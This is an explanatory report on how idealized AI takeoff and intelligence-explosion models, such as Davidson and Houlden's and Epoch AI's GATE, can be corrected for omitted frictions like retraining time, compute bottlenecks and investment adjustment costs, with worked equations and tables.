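# Correcting idealized AI takeoff models for frictions they leave out

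## What takeoff models calculate and what they leave out

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. The idea that this period could be short goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". More recently, economists and forecasters have turned this argument into mathematical models. Most of these are based on the economics of innovation, where a standard model relates the pace of technical progress to the number of researchers and to how hard new ideas have become to find.

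The equations in takeoff models describe a simplified world in which nobody stops work for a safety review and no government intervenes. A model is idealized if it leaves out some delays, costs or interruptions known to exist. A friction is anything that makes progress, or its effects, slower than the idealized model implies. An accelerant is an omitted factor that would make progress faster. Forecasters who want a probability they actually believe have to correct the model's output for both.

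### Capabilities and economic effects

In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), treated AI's capabilities separately from its effects on the world. For capabilities, he examined how quickly AI improves as AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. His main measure was the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. For effects on the world, his measures included the time it takes annual growth in economic output to climb from 5% to 20%.

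AI's economic effects could unfold more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities improve. Regulation or safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of most of the economy for decades after a fast takeoff of capabilities. Or delays to adoption might shrink as AI improves, so that the economic effects, once they start, arrive faster than the capabilities did. Davidson thinks the speed of the economic effects is probably more important than the speed of capabilities and also harder to forecast, and he warns that his economic measures leave out various possible delays.

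Later work gives more reasons to forecast AI capabilities and economic effects separately. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at the wider range of work that raises economic output. They also note that a company may keep employing people in research that AI could do, because adoption is slow or the rules require it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even AI that surpasses people across the board might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and regulatory compliance all take time. A correction for slow adoption therefore belongs mainly in a forecast of economic effects. Slow adoption affects capabilities only indirectly,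 for example when lower revenue leaves an AI company with less money for chips.

### The feedback loop, step by step

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden model a takeoff in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Their model runs from when an AI company deploys systems that can fully automate its AI research until software reaches a ceiling beyond which no further improvement is possible. They suppose that, at the start, 30 equally capable AIs replace each human researcher, and that each AI thinks 30 times faster than a person. "Software" covers every source of AI progress other than computing power (compute): algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the tools built around a model.

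Better software lets the same chips run more, faster or cleverer AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Three things in the model work against this loop: improvements get harder to find, researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and the compute available for experiments stays fixed.

The loop speeds up if the returns to research, written r, are above 1, and fades if they are below 1. Here r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the input doubles software twice, which quadruples research labour, so the next doubling of input takes less time than the last. If r is 0.5, labour grows by a factor of only about 1.4 while the next doubling requires twice as much research input, so progress slows.

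Davidson and Houlden turn this into a rule for successive doublings of software:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The extra parameter p measures how much the pace responds to more labour working in parallel. At the median value of 0.3, twice as many researchers raise the pace by about 23%. Each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the one before if r is 1.2, and 89% as long if r is 2.4. If r is 0.6, each takes 115% as long, so progress decelerates. The rule also lowers r by a constant amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

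Three parameters drive most of the results.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The range for the initial speed-up rests partly on small surveys of AI researchers. For r, Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision by the research group Epoch AI. They raise it to about 4, because better training also yields more capable models and because the estimate leaves out gains made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware has offered, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software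 matures. They say their estimate of the distance to the ceiling involves a fair amount of guesswork. They compare the compute needed to train such an AI with an estimate of the compute a human brain uses while learning over a lifetime, and then guess how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

Other estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published central values including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The forecast depends heavily on which estimate is used. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get a loop in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. They note that this figure holds only if r stays constant and no other bottleneck emerges.

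Davidson and Houlden run their rule many times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges. In about 60% of runs (57% before rounding), at least three years of AI progress occur within one year, and in about 20% (18%), at least ten years do. The shares fall to 41% and 12% when the same progress must occur within four months. "Years of progress" means overall progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress in that year.

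If the pace held steady after the initial jump, a speed-up of 6 would deliver three years of progress in one, and a speed-up of 20 would deliver ten. The distribution that Davidson and Houlden chose for the speed-up gives equal weight to every doubling between 2 and 32, which puts about 60% of the weight above 6 and about 17% above 20. Those shares nearly match the model's one-year results, which suggests that acceleration in some runs and deceleration in others roughly cancel over a year, and that the one-year results depend mostly on the assumed initial jump. The match fails over four months, when a steady pace would deliver three years of progress in only 21% of cases, half the model's share. A friction that shrinks the initial jump therefore strongly affects the one-year result, while one that stops later acceleration mainly affects the more extreme results.

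### Why the result is conditional

Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that compute for AI research stays constant and that nobody pauses to help people understand developments, make sure the work is safe or assess legal risk. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) keeps improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years, and that progress follows smooth trends, with no radical new paradigm and no sudden exhaustion of the current one. Daniel Eth and Davidson make similar assumptions in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They hold hardware constant, while acknowledging that it probably won't be in reality, and suppose that social factors do not slow progress.

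The 60% is thus a conditional output, meaning what the model predicts if its stated assumptions hold. An all-things-considered forecast gives the forecaster's final probabilities after allowing for what the model omits or gets wrong. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 57%, thinks there is a 70% chance that no long pause will occur, and gives a 20% chance of three years' progress in one if there is such a pause. Their forecast is 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 46%. The 70% and 20% are invented for this example, and the model can't supply them.

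Monte Carlo simulation, which draws parameters at random and collects the results, shows how uncertainty about the parameters affects the answer. It can give a false sense of completeness, because every run uses the same equations. Whatever its value of r, no run contains a month in which a company's lawyers hold up a deployment, because the equations have no term for such delays. Wider parameter ranges do not help much. A low draw for the initial speed-up could stand in for a missing friction, but only if whoever set the range had that friction in mind, and even then a uniformly slower pace approximates a halt poorly.

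In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and becomes cheaper to run fast enough. He drew input values at random 200,000 times from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty he measures. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments, so they would add nothing to that uncertainty however severe they were.

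### Four kinds of friction

Chan and colleagues group frictions by cause: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. Grouping them by their effect on the path of progress is more useful for correcting a model, because the effect determines how to calculate the correction.

One-off delays shift the takeoff path later without changing its shape. Davidson (2023), for example, counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform even if it would take up to a year of engineering and reorganisation before the AI performs it in practice. A firm has to do this work only once for each task.

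**Recurring delays** occur in every cycle of improvement. Training a new frontier model, for instance, takes about three months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and thinks it very unlikely that it can shrink towards zero. He shows that if each cycle improves AI by a fixed proportion and no cycle can be shorter than some minimum, the growth rate stops rising and growth becomes a steady exponential, possibly a very fast one. Davidson and Houlden tried a variant of their model in which some software gains go into shortening training runs, and their results barely changed.

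Some frictions **lower growth rates** by making each unit of effort less productive. The standard example is a shortage of compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a worked example that fixes compute at one unit and keeps adding AI researchers. Research output rises towards a ceiling of about 32.

**Outside interruptions** come from politics, law or conflict. Ord lists several possible restrictions, including enforced pauses at set capability levels, monthly limits on capability gains and bans on particular methods. Unlike other frictions, an interruption may never happen, and its timing and length depend on decisions made outside the loop.

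Suppose software doubles once a month, so that twelve doublings take a year. A single three-month delay, a delay of about a week at every doubling, and a 20% cut in the growth rate would each stretch the year to fifteen months. A one-in-four chance of a twelve-month halt also gives fifteen months on average, though the actual time would be either twelve months or twenty-four. If progress accelerates until a doubling takes only a week, the single delay still adds three months in total, and the 20% cut lengthens each doubling from seven days to about nine. But the week-long delay at every doubling lengthens it to fourteen days, which halves the pace. A forecaster who has measured a friction at today's speed and put it in the wrong category can therefore be badly wrong about its effect later on.

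### Omitted accelerants

Takeoff models also leave out things that would speed up progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops beyond software. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. The paper estimates the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% with chip design added, and 90% with chip production as well. It adds that the overall likelihood is lower, because the analysis sets aside regulation and conflict. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data.

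These accelerants also take time to have an effect. Chip factories need many months to adopt new technology and produce a large stock of new chips, and building a new factory takes years. Chip production can therefore do little to speed up a takeoff that ends within a year, but it can greatly shorten one that would otherwise stall. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reasons this way in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Partly because his group's model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, he raises its probability of a takeoff shorter than three years by more than its probability of one shorter than a year. He corrects the same model in the opposite direction when forecasting the date at which AI fully automates coding, moving that date later to allow for data shortages and unknown errors.

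### Where a correction can enter

A forecaster can correct a takeoff model for a friction in four places. The first is the equations, which can gain a new term such as a minimum length for each research cycle. The second is the parameters, as when Davidson and Houlden lower r from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing. The third is the output distribution, where the forecaster can move the median or put more probability on very slow takeoffs. The fourth is the weights on whole models, where the forecaster can give some of the probability to a rival model that already includes the friction. A shortage of compute could enter at any of the four, and a forecaster who doesn't record where it went in can easily correct for it twice.

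## Fixed delays and slower growth rates

A forecaster who corrects a takeoff model by changing its equations has to decide what form the friction takes. Corrections that look equally large early in a takeoff can lead to very different results later.

### One takeoff, four corrections

Suppose that the first doubling of AI software takes one month and that each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 0.8 months, the third 0.64, and the tenth about four days. The time for n doublings, in months, is

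1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8)

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 4.5 months, and twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold improvement, take 4.9 months. The total never exceeds five months, however many doublings there are. The equation therefore gives infinitely good software by a fixed date, a result called a finite-time singularity, although real software would hit a ceiling first.

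This takeoff's pace doubles after about three doublings of software, which is fast by published standards. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a central estimate of five doublings, with possible values as low as two or higher than ten.

The table applies four corrections to the example, with times in months except in the last column.

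| Correction | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Unlimited doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 | 4 days |
| A single six-month delay at the start | 10.5 | 10.9 | 11 | 4 days |
| Rate of progress halved | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 8 days |
| Half a month added to every doubling | 9.5 | 14.9 | No limit | 19 days |
| Ratio raised from 0.8 to 1 | 10 | 20 | No limit | 30 days |

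All four corrections put the tenth doubling between 8.9 and 10.5 months after the start, so the choice among them matters little for forecasting when software will be a thousand times better. They differ much more over the next ten doublings, which take two weeks after a single delay, a month at half the rate, five and a half months with half a month added each time, and ten months with the ratio at 1. During a takeoff, the length of the latest doubling is therefore much better evidence about the type of friction than the total time elapsed.

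Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time only if their lengths shrink towards zero. A single six-month delay and a halved growth rate both leave the ratio between successive doubling times at 0.8, so the singularity still occurs. The delay adds six months to the total time, and halving the rate doubles it. Adding half a month to every doubling prevents the singularity, because n doublings then take at least n/2 months. Raising the ratio to 1 also prevents it, because n doublings then take n months. If the ratio rises only to 0.9, the singularity still arrives after ten months, the same date as with the rate halved.

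With half a month added each time, the doubling time settles at half a month, a pace that still improves software about 17-million-fold in a year. How much the frictions matter in practice depends on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden's median distance to the ceiling is eleven tenfold gains in training efficiency, or about 37 doublings. If the example's ratios held all the way, those doublings would take ten months at half the rate, about two years with half a month added to each doubling, and about three years with the ratio at 1.

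### The lag from chip design to chip production

A delay can affect one feedback loop but not another. Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent. In the model, AI speeds up research on both software and chips, but the lag between designing a better chip and producing it delays only the gains in computing power per dollar.

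Such a lag matters more the faster designs improve. With a one-year lag, for example, if new designs double computing power per dollar every two years, the chips leaving the factory are about 30% less cost-effective than the latest designs. If AI designers managed a doubling every month, the chips would be twelve doublings behind, a factor of about 4,000.

The lag also rules out a singularity through chips alone. The AIs designing chips today run on chips designed at least a year ago, so existing designs limit the pace of chip research over the coming year. Software research can accelerate on the chips already installed, without waiting for new ones to be manufactured.

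Davidson's results show how much other frictions in the equations can matter. With best-guess inputs and no help from AI, his simplest calculation gives about 8 years to go from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. Modeling human investment more fully and adding some bottlenecks lengthens this to about 12 years, and including AI automation then shortens it to about 5. None of these figures allows for delays between developing AI systems and deploying them, because the equations omit those delays.

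### Retraining each model from scratch

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought treats retraining time and compute for experiments as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Retraining matters because many algorithmic improvements make AI more capable only after a developer trains a new model with them. The obvious correction is to add the three months a frontier training run takes to every generation of models, which would remove the singularity.

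Davidson instead corrects for training time by having developers use some efficiency gains to shorten training runs rather than to train more capable models. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, the same chips can train an equally capable model in half the time. Each time the pace of research doubles, the developer uses one doubling of software to halve the training time, so a pace that would have doubled after N doublings of software now doubles after N + 1.

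Retraining raises N from the central estimate of five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. It raises an N of one to two, so it weakens the most extreme takeoffs most. In the worked example, N is 3.1, and correcting for retraining raises the ratio from 0.8 to about 0.84. Ten doublings then take 5.2 months instead of 4.5, and twenty take 6.2 months instead of 4.9. The singularity arrives after about six and a half months instead of five.

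Davidson and Houlden put this rule into a variant of their model for Forethought.

| Progress | Period | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 56% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 19% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 14% | 12% |

Including retraining made very fast progress slightly more likely, which is odd for a friction. One probable reason is that the rule also allows longer training runs when progress slows, which softens the slowdown. Progress eventually slows in every simulated takeoff as software approaches its ceiling. Some of the difference is sampling noise, since the model without retraining gave one-year results a percentage point higher when Davidson and Houlden ran it for their main findings. They had also already allowed for training time when they estimated the initial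 speed-up, so the variant tests only how retraining affects later changes in pace.

A second calculation in Forethought's note on retraining gives a much larger effect. It starts just after a 100-day training run has produced AI that can automate the research. Half of the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and the other half to continually retraining the model. With N at about three, software reaches infinity after about 16 months, compared with about 5 months if every new algorithm is applied instantly and all the compute goes to research. Across the parameter values Davidson tried, retraining made the explosion 3 to 3.5 times as long, or 2 to 2.5 times as long if the initial training run lasted only 30 days.

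The gap between 20% longer and three times as long comes mainly from whether developers shorten their training runs before full automation. The smaller figure applies if they do so gradually as AI speeds up research, and the larger one applies if automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take 100 days.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, written when GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the largest models, estimates that training runs were getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that trend continued, frontier runs would last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. This counts against the smaller figure, though less than it might seem, because the best length for a run depends on how fast everything else is improving.

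Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile training run with a simple model of opportunity costs. In a simplified version of such a model, a developer has to finish by a certain date and uses the algorithms available when the run starts. A run of length L then achieves effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), where g is the growth rate of software efficiency. The best length is 1/g, which is almost nine months if software efficiency doubles every six months and about six weeks if it doubles every month. A developer facing faster progress would therefore want proportionally shorter runs, as Davidson assumes. But he warns that retraining could slow a takeoff much more if developers can't shorten runs by spreading training over enough chips working in parallel.

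### Simulating the leading training run

The AI Futures Project made a related correction in August 2026, when it began to explicitly simulate the leading AI model's training run. Its earlier takeoff model, like several others, multiplied all the compute a developer had spent on training by current software efficiency. In those models, a new algorithm therefore immediately upgraded training that had finished years before, without any additional compute.

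The simplest equation that avoids this is

dE/dt = T × S

E is the effective compute used to train the best model, T is the rate at which the developer uses compute for training, and S is the current efficiency of the software. The growth rate of E, written g, equals TS/E, so E = TS/g. For a given T and S, doubling the growth rate therefore halves the best model's effective compute. Davidson's rule also subtracts one doubling of software for each doubling of pace, although he reached it by a different argument.

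According to the AI Futures Project, the effect on its forecasts is a somewhat slower takeoff and a smaller chance of very fast ones. A rough calculation with the equation shows why the effect is modest. Suppose effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, and the growth rate of T × S suddenly becomes ten times higher. The best model's growth rate takes about five weeks to reach half the new rate. In the long run, the model stays about five weeks behind where instant upgrades would have put it. That delay hardly matters in a takeoff of several years, but it would lengthen a two-month takeoff by more than half. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, suspects that other steps that have to happen in sequence are still missing, and he uses his judgement to set a minimum length of six months for some of his simulated takeoffs.

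### Does compute cap the speed-up?

Retraining uses compute to turn better algorithms into better models. Finding those algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Whether this puts a limit on the speed of software progress depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists often describe such trade-offs with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

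Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and α sets the relative importance of compute and labour. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other, equals 1/(1 − ρ). More labour always raises the pace if the elasticity is 1, but if it is below 1 and compute is fixed, the pace has a ceiling. If α is one half, the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|) times the current pace.

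The table shows the pace of software progress as a multiple of today's, with compute held constant. The factor of 900 is the increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out their allowance for duplicated work.

| ρ | Elasticity | 900 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
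| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that the ceiling is low. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but point out that labour and capital are often hard to substitute elsewhere in the economy, citing Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. At that value, they argue, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The corresponding ceiling in the table is 5.7 times the current pace. Davidson and Houlden calculate that fitting three years of AI progress into one through software alone requires a speed-up of 6, slightly more than an elasticity of 0.7 would allow.

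Davidson replied in April 2025, in a research note for Forethought. Several of his objections concern the economic evidence. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would multiply labour many thousands of times. The studies measure what happens when a firm gets more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. They also tend to cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods are higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might do that in days or weeks.

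These are good reasons to distrust 0.7 for AI research, but they give little support to any particular alternative. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, depends heavily on what he finds plausible. He thinks unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would surely speed up today's software progress more than tenfold, because they could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimize every part of the system. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could simply hold that the maximum speed is low.

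Davidson's argument about experiments is stronger, because it challenges the assumption that an essential input is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic would reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson points out that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But total compute grew enormously over the same period, so this history can't show what would happen if it stopped growing.

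Data on individual innovations are mixed on whether compute limits algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among those that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year, which suggests a growing bottleneck for the most compute-intensive research. But Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

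The elasticity also determines whether progress accelerates, and even Davidson's own range does not settle the question. In his and Houlden's model, each doubling takes 2^(β − λs) times as long as the last. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ allows for duplicated work, and s is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, s is constant, and the median values (β = 0.25, λ = 0.6, s = 0.5) give a ratio of 0.97, so progress gradually accelerates. At any lower elasticity, s falls as labour becomes abundant. With 900 times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives an s of about 0.2 and a ratio of 1.09, while an elasticity of 0.71 gives an s of about 0.06 and a ratio of 1.16. Progress would still jump to several times today's pace when AI took over the research, but it would then slow down.

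Better returns to research would postpone this. If r started at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and the elasticity were 0.83, acceleration would last until labour had grown about 9,000-fold. Davidson says that differences within his preferred range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He seems to understate their effect, since the pace at the two ends of the range already differs by a factor of three when labour has grown 900-fold. His overall estimate still allows amply for a bottleneck, since he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

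Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) describes another way compute could stop the acceleration. Some algorithms help only when developers train larger models on more data. Davidson writes that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r should also halve, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software explosion.

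*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute, rather than labour, as the input that limits software progress. The paper estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year and uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030 to calculate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. A software-only explosion is impossible in such a model, however many AI researchers there are. A forecaster who accepts this model does not need to subtract anything from the results of a labour-driven model, because progress has a different cause in each.

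### Which frictions shrink as AI improves

A recurring delay prevents a singularity only if it stays above some minimum length. If the half-month delay in the worked example shrinks by 10% with every doubling, ten doublings take 7.7 months, twenty take 9.3, and the singularity returns at ten months. By the tenth doubling, the delay lasts about six days and the research about four, so a friction can take up most of the time per doubling without stopping the acceleration.

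Delays that consist mostly of thinking, coding or organizing should get shorter, because better AI can do more of that work and faster. Training runs can also get shorter, within the limits already described.

Training data are harder to classify as a fixed delay or a slower growth rate. Davidson argues in a 2026 article that improving data gets harder once AI surpasses human experts, because developers can no longer draw on existing human examples. The AI has to construct better examples itself, which takes thought and scarce compute. He argues that this handicap is about equally large at every later step. If each step takes 50% longer, ten doublings take 6.7 months in the worked example and twenty take 7.4, so progress still accelerates.

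Davidson describes a second one-time delay. Present-day AI understands current techniques partly because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about them. No such material will exist for the techniques that AI invents, so AI may be worse at using its own inventions until it learns efficiently from few examples. Davidson would be surprised if these data problems together made a software explosion take more than twice as long. His estimate assumes that AI can produce good new data roughly as fast as it does the rest of its research. If checking the data required slow experiments outside the computer, the delay could not shrink below a minimum length, and the acceleration would end.

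Physical construction is much harder to speed up, and some of its delays grow. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, every tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the lead time for acquiring more, or 3.6 months per doubling if spread evenly. Epoch AI notes that this could make it harder to get compute for experiments. Better AI might shorten planning and design, but somebody still has to build the power supply and the data centre.

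Delays set by law do not shrink unless legislators change them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would constrain companies most in a fast takeoff. Other frictions get worse the faster a company expands. Doubling a stock of chips in a month costs more than doubling it in a year, and economists represent this with adjustment costs on investment.

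## Adjustment costs built into economic models

Economists use the term "adjustment cost" for the extra expense of expanding quickly, or of quickly moving capital, computing power or labour. The faster a company or an economy makes these changes, the higher the cost. For example, if a company doubles its stock of machines over ten years, its usual suppliers can fill the orders and its own staff can install the machines. To do the same within a year, it has to outbid other buyers, pay overtime, train operators in a hurry and accept more disruption to its existing production.

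In the standard formula, the extra cost rises with the square of the speed:

total cost = I + (a/2) × I²/K

Each dollar's worth of new capital costs 1 + ag/2 dollars, where a is a parameter measured in years and g is the growth rate of capital. This growth rate is I/K, where I is the value of the capital added per year and K is the existing stock of capital.

Suppose a is one year and a company owns $100 million of machines that never wear out. If it doubles this stock at a steady rate over ten years, the new machines cost $103.5 million. Doubling in one year costs $135 million, and doubling in one month costs $516 million.

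The extra cost rises with speed, so this friction gets worse in a fast takeoff. If the extra cost were a flat 10% of the price, the company would have no reason to wait. But the friction never imposes a minimum delay, since a company with a large enough budget can move at any speed.

### How GATE works

Epoch AI included adjustment costs in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues describe in *GATE* (2025). The model is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics. Simulations start in 2025 with about 10% of the world's work tasks automated, and are mainly of interest for the years until AI can perform all of them, including physical work.

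The loop begins with investment. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and all other capital. The planner tries to maximize the total benefit from consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

This investment produces effective compute. Better software improves every existing chip at once, while better hardware designs improve only new chips. The planner uses some of the compute to train AI and the rest to run it. Training compute accumulates over time, with each addition counted at the software efficiency when it is used, as in the AI Futures Project's model since August 2026.

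More training compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks. By default, the share starts to rise at about 10^30.5 operations and reaches 100% at 10^36.5, after an allowance for the extra capability AI gains from thinking longer. In between, each tenfold increase in compute automates about another 15% of tasks. The upper figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, which compare AI training with biological processes such as evolution. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible.

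The compute left for running AI supplies "digital workers" for the automated tasks. GATE combines the output of all tasks using the same kind of formula that economists use for compute and research labour, with an elasticity of about 0.6. At that value, tasks that only people can do limit total output, however many digital workers do the rest.

Even so, partial automation has large effects. Suppose AI labour became practically unlimited in every automated task and people moved to the remaining ones. As the automated share rose from 10% to 30%, output would grow by about half, even without additional capital. If that took two years, growth would average 23% a year. The planner then reinvests part of the higher output in chips, research and other capital, and the loop starts again.

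### The costs of expanding compute and other capital

For ordinary capital, GATE uses the standard formula with a set to one year. For compute, it uses a steeper one:

I_Q = (Q / χaH) × [(1 + aI_qH/Q)^χ − 1]

I_Q is total spending, I_q is what the new hardware would cost without adjustment costs, Q is the existing stock of computing power, and H is the computing power a dollar buys. By default, χ is 4 and a is two years. If χ were 2, the formula would reduce to the standard one.

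The table shows how much a dollar's worth of new capacity costs at different speeds.

| Capacity added per year, as a share of the existing stock | Ordinary capital | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10 |
| 200% | $2 | $39 |
| 300% | $2.50 | $100 |

Compute hardware wears out at 30% a year in GATE, so keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the basic price. Expanding the stock by 300% in a year takes thirty times the spending of expanding it by 100%. That expense would deter a company, but a planner who controls the whole world's output can afford it.

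The evidence for these values is uneven. For ordinary capital, Epoch AI cites a study of the British economy between 1970 and 2000 that estimates *a* at one to three years, and another with estimates from about 0.1 to 10. Epoch AI's default of one year is at the low end of the first range.

The two-year figure for compute is based on 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. Epoch AI has no comparable measurement for χ. It reasons that the supply chain for AI chips is unusually hard to expand, so costs should rise much more steeply than for ordinary capital, and it allows values from 3 to 5. The basic price of compute is estimated from 2023 eBay listings for Nvidia's H100 chip, which may already include a premium for scarcity.

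GATE converts the delay measured in the factory data into a cost. In reality, paying ten times as much would not get chips next month from a factory that hasn't been built, although other factories might switch to AI chips. GATE's planner can start expanding immediately, so the model probably understates this friction at the start of a sudden boom. It may overstate the friction later, because the formula counts computing power rather than chips. A factory that makes the same number of chips, each twice as powerful, incurs the same premium per dollar as one that doubles the number of chips it makes.

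Epoch AI's example of adjustment costs appears to contain a mistake. The example uses the standard formula, with the parameter *a* set to one year and a one-year investment equal to the whole existing capital stock. Epoch AI says adjustment costs consume about 70% of this investment, but the formula gives 27%. Epoch AI seems to have swapped the share lost with the share that becomes capital. With the default values for compute, the loss would be 63%.

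### Optional frictions

GATE has three optional modules that add frictions to the default model.

The labour reallocation module stops people from changing tasks. By default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately and at no cost to tasks that still need people. With the module on, they stop working. If AI labour is practically unlimited in the automated tasks, this reduces the economy's effective labour by the automated share, so by 40% once AI has automated 40% of tasks. Epoch AI regards both cases as unrealistic extremes. Real workers need time to retrain, search for jobs and move house.

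To model investor uncertainty, the user lists several possible limits to automation and gives each a probability. The planner cannot tell whether a limit is the true one until automation passes it, so it invests more cautiously. But the true limit is always the highest one on the list. If the list includes full automation, it will eventually happen, and uncertainty can only delay the takeoff.

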